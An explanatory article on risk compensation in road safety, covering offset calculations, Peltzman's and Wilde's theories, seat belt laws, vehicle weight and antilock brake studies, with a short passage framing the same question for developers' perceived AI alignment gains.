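# Risk compensation, from road safety and banking to AI development

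## What risk compensation is and how it is measured

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when one feels better protected. A driver whose car has better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, which offsets some of the safety the brakes would otherwise have added. Gibson and Crooks wrote in 1938 that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same relative margin. Smeed, writing in 1949, accepted that there is nearly always some such tendency but saw no reason why it should exactly cancel the gain. The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans quotes both remarks in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991). Much of the argument in road safety since then has been about how much of the gain people give back.

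### Neighbouring ideas

Road-safety researchers often prefer the wider term "behavioural adaptation", which covers every change in behaviour that a safety measure causes, including changes for the better. Pfafferott's *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design* recounts that an OECD expert group adopted the word "adaptation" in its 1990 report because it describes the adjustment without assuming a theory of its cause. Evans similarly objected that the name "risk compensation" includes an explanation when it should only describe.

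Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. A seat belt makes a crash less deadly for the driver, whereas insurance only shifts part of the cost to an insurer, who cannot see how carefully the policyholder drives. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) explains that this hidden information is central to the economists' definition. Banks that expect a rescue are another standard case. Risk compensation can occur without an insurer or rescuer, but it can still hurt other people. For example, a belted driver who speeds up endangers pedestrians. This shift of harm onto people the safety measure doesn't protect is called risk displacement.

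People may also respond to one safety measure by relaxing another. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) treats this as risk compensation. Dropping a precaution is not always distinct from taking a new risk, since standing closer to a masked stranger is both. In other settings the difference is clear. A factory that fits guards to its machines and then runs them faster is taking more risk in exchange for output. If it keeps the old speed and dismisses its safety inspectors, it is cutting its spending on safety. Both responses raise the same accident figures, but a rule that fixes the number of inspectors would not limit the machines' speed.

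### The offset

The offset is the share of a safety measure's expected benefit that people lose by changing their behaviour. It compares what happened with the engineering effect, which is the benefit the measure would have brought if nobody had changed their behaviour:

offset = 1 − (observed reduction ÷ engineering effect)

Evans wrote the same relation as actual change = (1 + f) × engineering change, where f is a "feedback parameter" and the offset is −f.

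Suppose a device cuts deaths per crash by 40%, but drivers who have it crash 10% more often. Deaths then fall to 0.60 × 1.10 = 0.66 of their old level, a drop of 34%. The offset is 1 − 34/40 = 0.15, meaning the extra crashes cancel 15% of the benefit. Crashes would have to rise by two-thirds for the offset to reach 1, at which point the device would no longer reduce deaths.

For any device, if e is the engineering effect and g is the proportional rise in crashes, the offset equals g(1 − e)/e. A given rise in crashes therefore cancels a larger share of a weak device's benefit than of a strong one's. If the engineering effect is only 10%, that same 10% rise in crashes gives an offset of 0.9.

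Anyone reporting an offset also has to specify whose deaths they are counting, and per what unit. The device in the example doesn't protect pedestrians, so if drivers hit 10% more pedestrians, 10% more pedestrians die. The unit matters too. If a new cigarette were half as deadly and smokers responded by smoking twice as many, the offset would be 0 per cigarette but 1 per smoker.

Evans sorted the road-safety literature into bands, because the evidence was usually too rough for exact values. His examples run across the whole range.

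| Offset | Effect on safety | Example from Evans's review |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Better than expected | Casualties may also have fallen on roads that the 1974 US speed limit of 55 mph left unchanged |
| About 0 | As expected | Side-guard beams in car doors, which most drivers do not know about |
| Between 0 and 1 | Better, but less than expected | Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster, yet kept a larger margin against skidding |
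| About 1 | No change | New traffic signals altered the mix of crashes and left the total where it was |
| Above 1 | Worse | Drivers hit pedestrians about twice as often, relative to use, in painted crosswalks as in unpainted ones |

An offset near 1 does not by itself prove that anyone compensated. Road authorities install signals mainly to reduce delay, and a measure that had little engineering effect will also leave the accident total unchanged. The offset's accuracy also depends on the engineering estimate. In the worked example, if the device cut deaths per crash by 40% but its makers had promised 50%, an analyst who trusted the makers would report an offset of 0.32 instead of 0.15.

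### Safety as a price cut

Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of American car regulation set out the economic account, which treats risky driving as a good that people buy. The good is "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and inattention, and its price is an added chance of death. A safety device lowers that price, so people drive more intensely, just as they generally buy more of a good when it gets cheaper.

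Whether they end up safer depends on how much harder they drive. Total risk is the risk per unit of driving intensity multiplied by the number of units. If a device cuts the risk per unit by 40% and drivers increase intensity a little, most of the safety gain remains. If they increase it by two-thirds, the gain disappears, and if they increase it further, total risk is higher than before. Vrolix notes that Peltzman's theory does not predict which of these will happen. Many later versions assume that drivers take some of the gain as shorter journey times and some as safety, which puts the offset between 0 and 1.

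Evans doubted that drivers reason in this way. People who stroll to their cars after work do not seem to trade seconds against the risk of death once they are driving, and he found it hard to imagine a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. rather than 1:45. This is a fair objection to the model as a description of how drivers think, but it weakens the model's prediction less, since a driver can learn from experience that a car with good grip feels comfortable at a higher speed without calculating anything.

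### Wilde's risk homeostasis

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim in his theory of risk homeostasis. In it, people have a target level of risk, the amount they will accept for the benefits of an activity, and they adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. His entry *Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, likens the process to a thermostat. A slow heater makes a house's temperature swing more widely, but only a new setting on the dial changes the average. In the same way, Wilde argued, survivors learn from accidents how dangerous the roads are and become more or less careful, and their care determines the next year's accidents.

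It follows that a measure can bring only a temporary gain if it doesn't change the target level of risk. The offset tends to 1 when accidents are counted per hour of exposure. Better brakes and wider lanes may let people travel further for each death, but they will not reduce deaths per hour on the road. Lasting improvement requires changing how much risk people want, and Wilde favoured doing this by rewarding accident-free performance.

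One of his main examples was Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. According to Vrolix, deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, but accident rates returned to their earlier level within about a year. The episode is good evidence that drivers respond to the danger they perceive, but weak evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk, because the economic account also predicts the return to old habits. Once drivers had got used to the new side, the roads were about as dangerous as before.

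Long-run death rates count heavily against Wilde's theory. Evans pointed out that American traffic deaths per unit of distance were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour, so faster travel could in principle explain a fall in deaths per mile, but average speeds would have had to rise about tenfold to keep deaths per hour constant. Deaths per unit of distance also differed between roads, and were more than nine times as high on one class of rural road as on urban interstates. Wilde responded by counting accidents per head of population. He wrote in the ILO Encyclopaedia that this rate had shown no downward trend, after allowing for periods of high unemployment. But the rate per head, unlike the rate per hour on the road, depends on how widespread cars are as well as how dangerous driving is.

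Another objection is that nobody has a good way to observe the target. Vrolix reports the criticism that Wilde's theory does not explain in detail how people set their target or how a researcher could measure it. Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, adds that accident statistics and before-and-after studies of driving address only half of the theory, because they can show what happens to losses after a road or a car becomes safer but not whether people have a target. Aranguren and colleagues therefore distinguish compensation, a behaviour, from homeostasis, a proposed mental mechanism, and in their mask experiments they measured perceived risk as well as behaviour.

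The theory also has an internal problem. Wilde defined the target as the level of risk at which people expect the greatest overall benefit. A safety device changes the benefits and drawbacks of going faster, so by that definition it could also change the target. If the target can move, the theory predicts no particular offset and is hard to tell from Peltzman's. A fixed target would make the offset close to 1 nearly everywhere, which it is not. Evans allowed that people might keep some inner feeling of risk constant, so that a belted driver on a motorway feels as safe as a driver on a country road did in 1920. Even if they do, the motorway could still save lives.

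### When people compensate

If the offset varies from one measure to the next, it helps to know what makes it large. James Hedlund, who surveyed the debate in a lecture to a world conference on injury prevention, described compensation as people "using up" added safety through riskier actions. He proposed four conditions, which Vrolix sets out with a rule of thumb for each:

- People notice the measure. Drivers cannot respond to a steel beam hidden in a door, and Evans knew of no invisible safety change that had produced a measurable response.
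- The measure affects them. It makes the task easier or more awkward, or it changes how safe they feel.
- They have a motive to change. Someone who gains nothing by going faster has no reason to spend the extra safety on speed.
- They are free to change. Tight control of behaviour leaves no room for compensation, whereas most drivers have plenty of room, because the police enforce few traffic laws rigorously.

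An experiment by Evans and Herman in 1976 met all four. Drivers sat in a stationary car at a crossing on a private road and judged the last moment they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could switch the engine between strong and weak acceleration, and the drivers practised with each setting first. Strong acceleration added 0.50 seconds to the physical safety margin, but drivers then accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up 74% of the added margin.

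Elvik, a road-safety researcher whose work Vrolix also reviews, added that measures that make accidents less likely should lead to more compensation than measures that make them less harmful. Drivers get feedback from their brakes at every junction but none from an airbag until they crash.

Hedlund's conditions say when to expect compensation. They do not say how much.

### Why measurement is hard

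People choose much of their own safety equipment, so those who use it may already differ from those who don't. If careful drivers are more likely to wear seat belts, belted drivers will crash less often whatever the belt does to their behaviour, and a simple comparison with unbelted drivers will hide any compensation. The bias can also run the other way. American holders of a national racing licence had more crashes on ordinary roads than similar drivers without one. This comparison cannot show whether their skill made them bold, or whether bold drivers seek out racing licences and would have crashed even more without the training.

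Controlled tests remove that choice, but they usually remove the danger as well. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that the trade-off that drives compensation disappears without physical or financial risk. A crash test with dummies can estimate the engineering effect of a seat belt, but not how a belted person will drive. Cameras inside ordinary cars record driving under real risk, but drivers may behave better when they know they are being recorded, and reckless drivers are less likely to volunteer.

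Police reports describe real roads and real injuries, but only for trips that ended in a crash. The chance of dying on a trip is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance of dying if there is one. Compensation mostly affects the chance of a crash, but police reports can only help estimate the chance of dying in one. In the worked example above, an analyst who had only crash reports would find that deaths per crash fell by 40%, miss the 10% rise in crashes, and conclude that the offset was 0.

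Maheshri and Winston consider these flaws fatal for most policy uses. They put more trust in totals for whole states or countries, compared before and after a change in the law, because such totals also reflect the crashes that were avoided. This method can answer fewer questions, since it needs a law or some other outside event that changed safety in one place and not in another. Totals also average over people who respond very differently. Dulisse points out in *Methodological issues in testing the hypothesis of risk compensation* (1997) that not everyone subject to a measure will compensate, even if the hypothesis is true. A belt law gives no new protection to drivers who already wore belts, so a small average change may hide a large change among those who did not.

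### The question about AI

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers intend. Capability risk is the danger that a company or government accepts when it builds a more capable AI system, deploys it or gives it more autonomy. That danger includes loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests. A perceived alignment gain is a rise in decision-makers' belief that their systems are aligned, whether or not the belief is correct. The question is whether they would respond to such a gain by accepting more capability risk, and how much of the gain that would use up. Their belief matters as much as the actual alignment. In a model by Klebelsberg that Vrolix describes, safety declines whenever people's feeling of safety grows faster than their actual safety. If an alignment gain is wholly imaginary, the engineering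 effect is zero, so the offset formula is undefined and any extra capability risk is a pure loss. Pedestrians who trusted the painted crosswalks were in much the same position, because the paint gave them no physical protection from cars.

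## Seat belts, heavier cars and the people outside the car

Peltzman's theory does not predict the size of the offset, so he tried to measure it on American roads. In the mid to late 1960s the federal government had made several safety devices compulsory in new cars. According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), they included seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy, a windscreen that resists penetration, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. The Cato Institute cites a prediction that the seat belt standards would cut the death rate among car occupants 10 to 25% by 1972.

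### Peltzman's estimate

Peltzman took the engineering effect from technical studies, which implied that road deaths would be 20% higher without the devices, so the devices should have cut deaths by about a sixth. He then used the past relationship between death rates and economic and other conditions to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, and compared this estimate with the actual rate. His most confident conclusion was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

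Peltzman called the offsets "virtually complete" in his summary, which LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* reprints. His offsets included both risk compensation and the safety that people would have bought without any rule. If half of all buyers would have chosen seat belts anyway, the rule can add safety only for the other half, even if nobody drives differently. So the offset from drivers' behaviour could be well below 1 even if the rules brought no benefit at all. Peltzman (2007), in *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations*, still distinguished the two effects.

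He also reported that, over time, some car occupants survived who would otherwise have died, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents rose. This pattern did not appear when he compared places instead of years. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a longer version for the American Enterprise Institute, Peltzman (1975) more cautiously called the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

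LibreTexts gives a small model in which a sensible driver cancels the whole safety gain. Let x be the accident risk the driver accepts and S the quality of the car's safety features. The driver gets driving intensity equal to S × x, and chooses x to maximise

(1 − x)^c × (S × x)^d

where c is the weight the driver gives to avoiding accidents and d the weight given to driving hard. The best choice is x = d/(c + d). S has dropped out, so a safer car leaves the accident risk where it was. With equal weights the driver accepts a 50% risk, a deliberately unrealistic figure. If S doubles, an engineer would expect the risk to fall to 25%, but the driver doubles the intensity and stays at 50%.

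This offset is exactly 1 because of the preferences the formula assumes. A driver who doesn't want to go above a certain speed would keep part of the improvement as lower risk. The model therefore shows only that Peltzman's result is possible.

The data were hard to interpret because American deaths per unit of distance had long been falling, by an average of 3.5% a year according to Science Serving Society. Five years at that pace lowers the death rate by 16%, about as much as the devices should have lowered it. A modest error in the assumed trend could therefore hide the whole benefit or show one that didn't exist.

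### The re-estimates

Critics soon reworked the calculation. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, rejected the assumptions, the model and the data. When he accounted separately for cars and motorcycles, the modified model showed that regulation had reduced deaths. The separation is important because more motorcyclists die when more people ride, however car drivers behave. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, which appeared with a reply from Peltzman, reports that his equations for changes over time, when reconstructed, were too unstable to support predictions. Their results for important factors also disagreed with those from his comparison between places.

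Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting in time-series data but concluded that the engineering effects appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with a richer data set and found little or no offsetting. Similar methods had produced offsets of about 1, well below 1 and close to 0.

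Official counts of lives saved had a different weakness. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that the early standards may have saved about 28,230 lives. It extrapolated from crashes in North Carolina and assumed that cars of each model year crash in proportion to their number on the road. This assumption rules out compensation, because it means that people in newer, safer cars crash no more often than anyone else. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, later credited vehicle safety technologies with saving 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. It also used crash data, from which it is hard to tell whether a device has led to more crashes.

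Peltzman later called his 1975 paper "primitive". He told Chris Strong of the Chicago Booth Review, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (2016), that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He said that he had never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt, and that his critics accepted the basic theory and disputed only the size of the response. He also remembered the result differently. In the interview, he said that drivers had more accidents but milder ones, so the number of driver deaths did not change. In 1975 he had written that some occupants survived but more pedestrians died, which would mean that drivers kept part of their safety gain.

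### Why researchers count deaths outside the car

Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), explain how to separate a belt's protection from its effect on driving. Occupant deaths reflect both. A driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so it can affect them only by changing how the driver behaves. If belts make drivers less careful, more pedestrians and cyclists should die.

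Researchers can run this test without knowing how fast anyone drove, because the United States records every fatal crash. But the test misses belted drivers who speed up only on motorways, where they endanger people in cars but no pedestrians or cyclists. Pedestrians might also become more careful as traffic gets faster, which would hide part of the change in driving.

A modest rise in deaths outside vehicles is also easy to miss unless the data cover many states and years. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 people a year died inside vehicles and about 5,000 outside them. That is roughly 100 outside deaths per state, and chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 10 from one year to the next.

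### What the seat belt laws did

New York introduced the first American seat belt law in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had followed. Because the laws started at different times, Cohen and Einav could compare states that had just passed one with states that had not. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country in a given year. Earlier studies, many of which followed a single change in the law, disagreed about whether deaths among people outside the car had risen.

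Cohen and Einav also had data on belt use. Simply comparing belt use with deaths can mislead, because people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so the two can rise together even if belts do no harm. Cohen and Einav think this is probably why some researchers, including Garbacz in later work, found more deaths where more people wore belts. To avoid this, they used only the changes in belt use caused by the laws, a method called instrumental variables. They found that belt use clearly reduced occupant deaths and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside the car.

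Belts still saved fewer lives than the government expected. For a rise in belt use from 68% to 90%, the federal estimate was 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav's was about 1,500 to 3,000. Treating the federal figure as the engineering effect gives an offset between 0.46 and 0.73. But if careless driving explained the whole gap, crashes would have to rise by roughly 7 to 12%, and deaths of pedestrians and cyclists should rise about as much. The gap could also arise without any change in driving, because cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law and the drivers most likely to crash may remain unbelted.

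Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the estimates for the laws and extended the data to 2019. They distinguished primary enforcement, which lets police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, from secondary enforcement, which applies only if police have already stopped the driver for something else. They also tried a newer estimator because the usual method can give misleading estimates when a law's effect varies between states or over time.

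| Type of law | Occupant deaths, 1983–1997 (Cohen and Einav) | Occupant deaths, 1983–2019 (Anderson and colleagues) | 1983–2019, newer estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary from the start | Down 5.9% | Down 9.1% | Similar fall |
| Secondary | Down 4.0% | Down 3.8% | No clear change |
| Later upgrade from secondary to primary | No clear further change | No clear further change | No clear further change |

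Across the main methods used, primary seat belt laws were associated with 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths and no clear rise in deaths among people outside the car. In one analysis, occupant deaths per mile were 5.1% lower in the year a primary law took effect and 8.6% lower from the fourth year on. This lasting reduction is hard to reconcile with Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which predicts only a temporary one.

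A few estimates do show more deaths among people outside the car. The main analysis gives every state equal weight, so Wyoming counts as much as California. When Anderson and colleagues weighted states by population, upgrades from secondary to primary enforcement were associated with significantly more of these deaths in three of four versions of the analysis. They call this consistent with risk compensation. It also resembles Peltzman's pattern, because the upgrades did not clearly reduce occupant deaths any further.

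The finding is fragile, though. Grouping upgrades with laws that were primary from the start gives a fall in occupant deaths and, without the population weights, a slight fall in deaths outside the car. Other changes in the most populous states around the time of their upgrades could also have produced the weighted result. Compensation may well have happened in some places, but a national offset near 1 does not fit these data. With 35,000 deaths inside vehicles and 5,000 outside, deaths outside would have to rise by about 40% to cancel a 5.9% fall inside.

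### Heavier cars

A seat belt can hurt a pedestrian only if its wearer drives differently, but a heavier car can hurt other people even if its owner drives exactly as before. If two 3,000-pound cars collide head-on at a combined speed of 60 mph and stick together, each car's speed changes by 30 mph. If one of them weighs 4,000 pounds instead, the crash is gentler for its occupants, whose speed changes by only about 26 mph, and more violent for those in the other car, whose speed changes by about 34 mph.

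In *Pounds that Kill* (2011), Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer studied police-reported collisions from eight states. They found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the baseline chance of a death by 47%, whatever the weight of one's own car. The danger was greater still if the other vehicle was a sport utility vehicle, pickup or minivan. They focused on the other vehicle's weight because people who choose heavy cars may drive differently, whereas drivers have little choice over which car hits them.

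Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, repeated the analysis with newer cars in Texas. An extra 1,000 pounds in the other vehicle raised the chance of a death by 31%, from a baseline of about one death per 900 vehicles in two-car collisions. They suggest that the figure is lower than 47% because modern cars are safer. An extra 1,000 pounds in one's own car lowered the risk by a similar amount. They trust that estimate less because people choose their own cars, but physics gives reason to expect some symmetry between the two effects.

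If the two effects are equal, weight creates a prisoners' dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. The table uses Duong and Scott's 31% and sets the risk of death in a two-car collision at 100 when both cars have ordinary weight.

| Risk to you | Other car has ordinary weight | Other car is 1,000 pounds heavier |
|---|---|---|
| Your car has ordinary weight | 100 | 131 |
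| Your car is 1,000 pounds heavier | 69 | 100 |

You are safer in the heavier car whatever the other person drives. But if you both buy one, your risk in these collisions returns to 100, and you have both paid for a larger car and more fuel. You lose the safety gain even though neither of you drives any less carefully.

American cars have become heavier since the 1980s. According to NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, the average weight fell from 4,060 pounds in 1975 to 3,228 in 1980, probably because of higher petrol prices and new fuel-economy rules. It had returned to its 1975 level by 2005. The increase alone does not prove an arms race, since people also like large cars for their space. Duong and Scott found very little direct evidence that buyers respond to the weight of other people's cars.

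Duong and Scott looked at safety ratings, which currently leave out weight. In the main frontal crash tests, a car hits a fixed barrier, which simulates a collision with a car of equal weight. A top award from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers founded, raised a model's sales by about 11%. Duong and Scott calculated that if ratings gave credit for weight, buyers would choose cars about 7 pounds heavier for every 100 pounds the average car gained. If buyers kept responding to one another at that rate, an initial 100-pound increase would grow to about 107.5 pounds and then stop.

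The 7 pounds is a rough figure, because in the simpler version of the model a top award lowers the chance of death by 160% of the baseline, which is impossible. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Rating designers therefore face an awkward choice, because a more accurate rating could make the roads more dangerous for people in lighter cars.

Counting deaths among non-occupants would not detect this kind of risk displacement, because most of the people a heavier car endangers in these collisions are in another car, and the seat belt studies would class them as occupants. The people left unprotected are mainly those in lighter vehicles when the measure is extra weight, but include everyone the driver might hit when it is a seat belt.

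### When someone else bears the harm

Careless driving and heavy cars both harm other people because the person who chooses the risk bears only part of the harm. In *Safety at Any Price?* (1977), Oi describes people as taking more risk until the benefit of a little more no longer exceeds its expected accident cost to them. He also cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's rule that the best level of risk for society minimises the sum of accident costs and prevention costs. That sum includes harm to third parties, which the individual can ignore.

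Suppose a driver can speed up in five steps, with benefits worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 in turn. Each step adds an expected harm of 3 to the driver and 4 to other people. A driver who considers only their own harm takes the first four steps, but only the first two are worth taking if we count everyone's harm, which is 7 per step. Now suppose a seat belt cuts the driver's own harm per step from 3 to 1.

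| | Without the belt | With the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the driver takes | 4 | 5 |
| Steps worth taking if everyone's harm counts | 2 | 3 |
| Total harm to the driver | 12 | 5 |
| Total harm to other people | 16 | 20 |

If the driver had stayed at four steps, the belt would have cut the driver's harm from 12 to 4. Instead, that harm falls to 5, an offset of 0.13. Total harm should have fallen by 8 but falls by only 3, an offset of 0.63. A study of drivers alone would miss most of the lost benefit.

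When everyone's harm counts, the belt also raises the number of steps worth taking from two to three, so some extra speed is a sensible use of better protection. But the driver was already going too fast, and speeding up further is a problem because the belt doesn't protect the people outside the car. Other people may also share the driver's own losses, as insurers and taxpayers do in banking, which gives the driver even more incentive to take risks.

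If the driver had to pay for the harm to others, each step would cost 5 with the belt on, and the driver would stop at three. Anderson and Auffhammer considered charges of this kind for vehicles. They estimated the cost of the risk to others at about 27 cents per gallon of petrol for the growth in vehicle weight since 1989, and at about $1.08 per gallon for all the deaths that drivers impose on others. They compared a fuel tax with a per-mile charge that rises with vehicle weight, and found that the owners of most vehicles would pay similar amounts under either. A speed limit could also restrain the driver in the example, but it would not reduce the risk added by the extra weight of a car whose owner already obeys it.

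## Antilock brakes, airbags and driver assistance

A seat belt does nothing until the car crashes or brakes hard, but antilock brakes change how the car handles. When a driver brakes hard on a slippery road, ordinary brakes can lock the wheels, making the car skid and stop responding to the steering. An antilock system detects a locked wheel, then releases and reapplies the brake far faster than a driver could by pumping the pedal, so the driver can steer around an obstacle while braking.

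Drivers can feel this difference and use it. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans describes how people might learn to drive faster without knowing that their car has antilock brakes. With ordinary brakes, an emergency stop on snow may end in a skid, and the driver learns to be more careful. With antilock brakes, the car stays under control, so the driver learns that the speed was fine and may go slightly faster next time. Drivers don't learn this from an airbag, because it doesn't make any manoeuvre easier.

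Early expectations for antilock brakes were high. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports a German engineer's prediction that fitting them to every car would cut accidents involving injury or heavy damage by 10 to 15%. Such predictions assumed that drivers would keep their old speeds and following distances, so they estimated the effect of the brakes alone.

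### Taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo

Aschenbrenner and Biehl used a Munich taxi fleet to test Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis. Some of the taxis had antilock brakes, and the rest were otherwise identical. They assigned drivers to the taxis at random, so careful drivers could not choose the cars with antilock brakes. They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983, and in 1985 and 1986 they studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes and measured how hard the taxis accelerated and braked.

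The taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. According to Vrolix, the drivers with antilock brakes drove faster, took curves more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and braked extremely hard more often. They also got into more situations in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways the drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions.

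Although the two groups had similar accident totals, Evans notes that they had different types of crashes, and that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented. If so, the brakes did some good, and a simple count of accidents would overstate how much changes in driving offset their benefit. But Vrolix reports no difference in severity in a further year of the company's records, and more accidents on slippery roads among the taxis with antilock brakes. The two accounts may describe different sets of accidents.

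Sagberg, Fosser and Saetermo (1997) compared the two devices directly in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*. Like Elvik, they expected drivers to compensate more for antilock brakes than for airbags. They filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport, recording speed, lane position and the gap to the vehicle in front, and questioned the drivers when they arrived.

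Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front by an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. At 80 km/h, the 0.6-second difference is about 13 metres. The brakes made no difference to speed, possibly because heavy traffic kept drivers from going as fast as they liked. Drivers with antilock brakes also wore seat belts less often, but this may have been due to the kind of driver or car. Sagberg and colleagues took the shorter gaps as support for their expectation. But they had not assigned the taxis at random, so the same doubt applies to the gaps to some extent.

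Drivers also compensated for antilock brakes in experiments on closed tracks. Vrolix describes a Canadian test with 81 people, in which those who had seen what antilock brakes could do drove faster through a curve and accelerated harder than those who had not. In another track test, reported by Issues in Science and Technology, drivers who had practised with antilock brakes on wet surfaces drove slightly faster. Their emergency stops were then as long as with ordinary brakes, so the extra speed offset the entire gain in stopping distance.

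### Fewer collisions, more cars leaving the road

American insurers found little sign of the predicted benefit. Their research body, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared 1991 models without antilock brakes to the 1992 versions that had them. Owners made about 8 claims per 100 vehicles in both groups, and the average claim was $2,215 without the brakes and $2,293 with them. Neither the rate nor the size of claims differed significantly, even in northern states in winter.

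Evans looked for a smaller effect in police records, using seven General Motors models that gained antilock brakes in 1992. In Texas, the cars with antilock brakes had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry ones, while the cars without them had 1,219 and 4,865. The ratio of wet to dry crashes was therefore 26% lower with the brakes. The ratio was also about 10% lower for other 1992 models than for other 1991 models, so part of the difference was not due to the brakes. After correcting for this, Evans estimated that antilock brakes reduced the ratio by 18% in Texas and by 10% in five states combined.

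If a fifth of crashes happen on wet roads, and the brakes make no difference on dry ones, a 10% reduction on wet roads lowers total crashes by only about 2%. Neither the Munich experiment nor the insurance comparison was precise enough to detect such a small change. A 2% benefit would give an offset of roughly 0.8 to 0.87 relative to the German prediction. This comparison is rough because the prediction was for serious accidents and may have been too optimistic.

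On wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. As with the heavier car, physics could have shifted the risk even if drivers behaved no differently, because a car that stops more quickly gives the driver behind less time to react.

Kahane at NHTSA reported the most worrying figures. With antilock brakes, fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads fell by 24%, but fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road rose by 28%. For non-fatal crashes, the fall was 14% and the rise was 19%. Risk compensation could explain the rise if drivers had begun to take bends faster.

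Counting deaths outside the car is less useful here than it was for seat belts, because antilock brakes keep the car steerable, which can save a pedestrian. Vrolix reports that Farmer and colleagues found fewer fatal crashes in which people outside the car died and more in which its own occupants died. This is the opposite of what Peltzman reported, but it does not rule out faster driving, because the brakes' benefit to pedestrians could have hidden the added danger.

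### The American search for a cause

NHTSA set up a nine-task research programme to find out why more cars were running off the road. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes several possible causes besides risk compensation and how the agency tested them.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor brakes | Track tests on many surfaces | Shorter stops on most surfaces, but 27% longer on loose gravel |
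| Misunderstanding and wrong use | National telephone survey | Many drivers did not know what the system did, or whether they had it |
| Oversteering | Driving simulator and test track | Some drivers steered too much, but this rarely took them off the road |
| Faster or riskier driving | Speed measurements and instrumented cars | No significant difference |

Misuse is a plausible cause because an antilock system makes the brake pedal vibrate. According to Issues in Science and Technology, in one of the first accidents involving the system, a police officer in a high-speed chase felt the unfamiliar vibration and took his foot off the brake. The survey found that drivers often misread such signals.

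According to the oversteering theory, a driver who panics and fears that braking will not be enough may also wrench the steering wheel. With ordinary brakes, the front wheels have probably locked, so steering has little effect and the car slides into whatever is ahead. With antilock brakes, the car turns, misses the obstacle and may leave the road. Antilock brakes would therefore change the kind of crash without changing how the driver behaves.

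Mazzae and colleagues tested whether people drive faster with antilock brakes by measuring the speeds of passing cars at four sites on Ohio highways, in wet and dry conditions. They used a laser speed gun and filmed the number plates to identify which cars had antilock brakes. They found no significant difference in speed at any site between cars with antilock brakes and cars without them. Cars with antilock brakes had a slightly higher average speed at every site, but newer cars also went faster and are more likely to have antilock brakes.

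The agency then lent people six instrumented cars, each for two months, with the antilock system working for only one of those months. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002) again found no significant difference in speed, acceleration, steering, following distance or lane changes. The equipment was sensitive enough to detect the expected differences between age groups.

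Mazzae and colleagues concluded from the programme that drivers do not compensate for antilock brakes in real driving, which goes further than their data. Evans had argued that a rise in average speed of about 1% would matter for safety but be extremely hard to observe in traffic, and that rollovers are especially sensitive to speed. He thought some rise in speed was inescapable, because many drivers told him they sometimes drove faster because of the brakes, and none was confident of ever having driven slower. But these drivers came from his audiences, which were not a random sample, and people's accounts of their own driving cannot show how large the rise was.

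The American and European results may also both be right. Taxi drivers driving to an airport are probably in a hurry, and they drive enough to learn what their brakes can do. Many ordinary American drivers did not know whether they had antilock brakes, so they may not have met Hedlund's first condition, that people notice the measure. Evans's driver on the snow can learn how the brakes behave without knowing about the system, but only after braking hard enough to trigger it, and one month may be too short for that.

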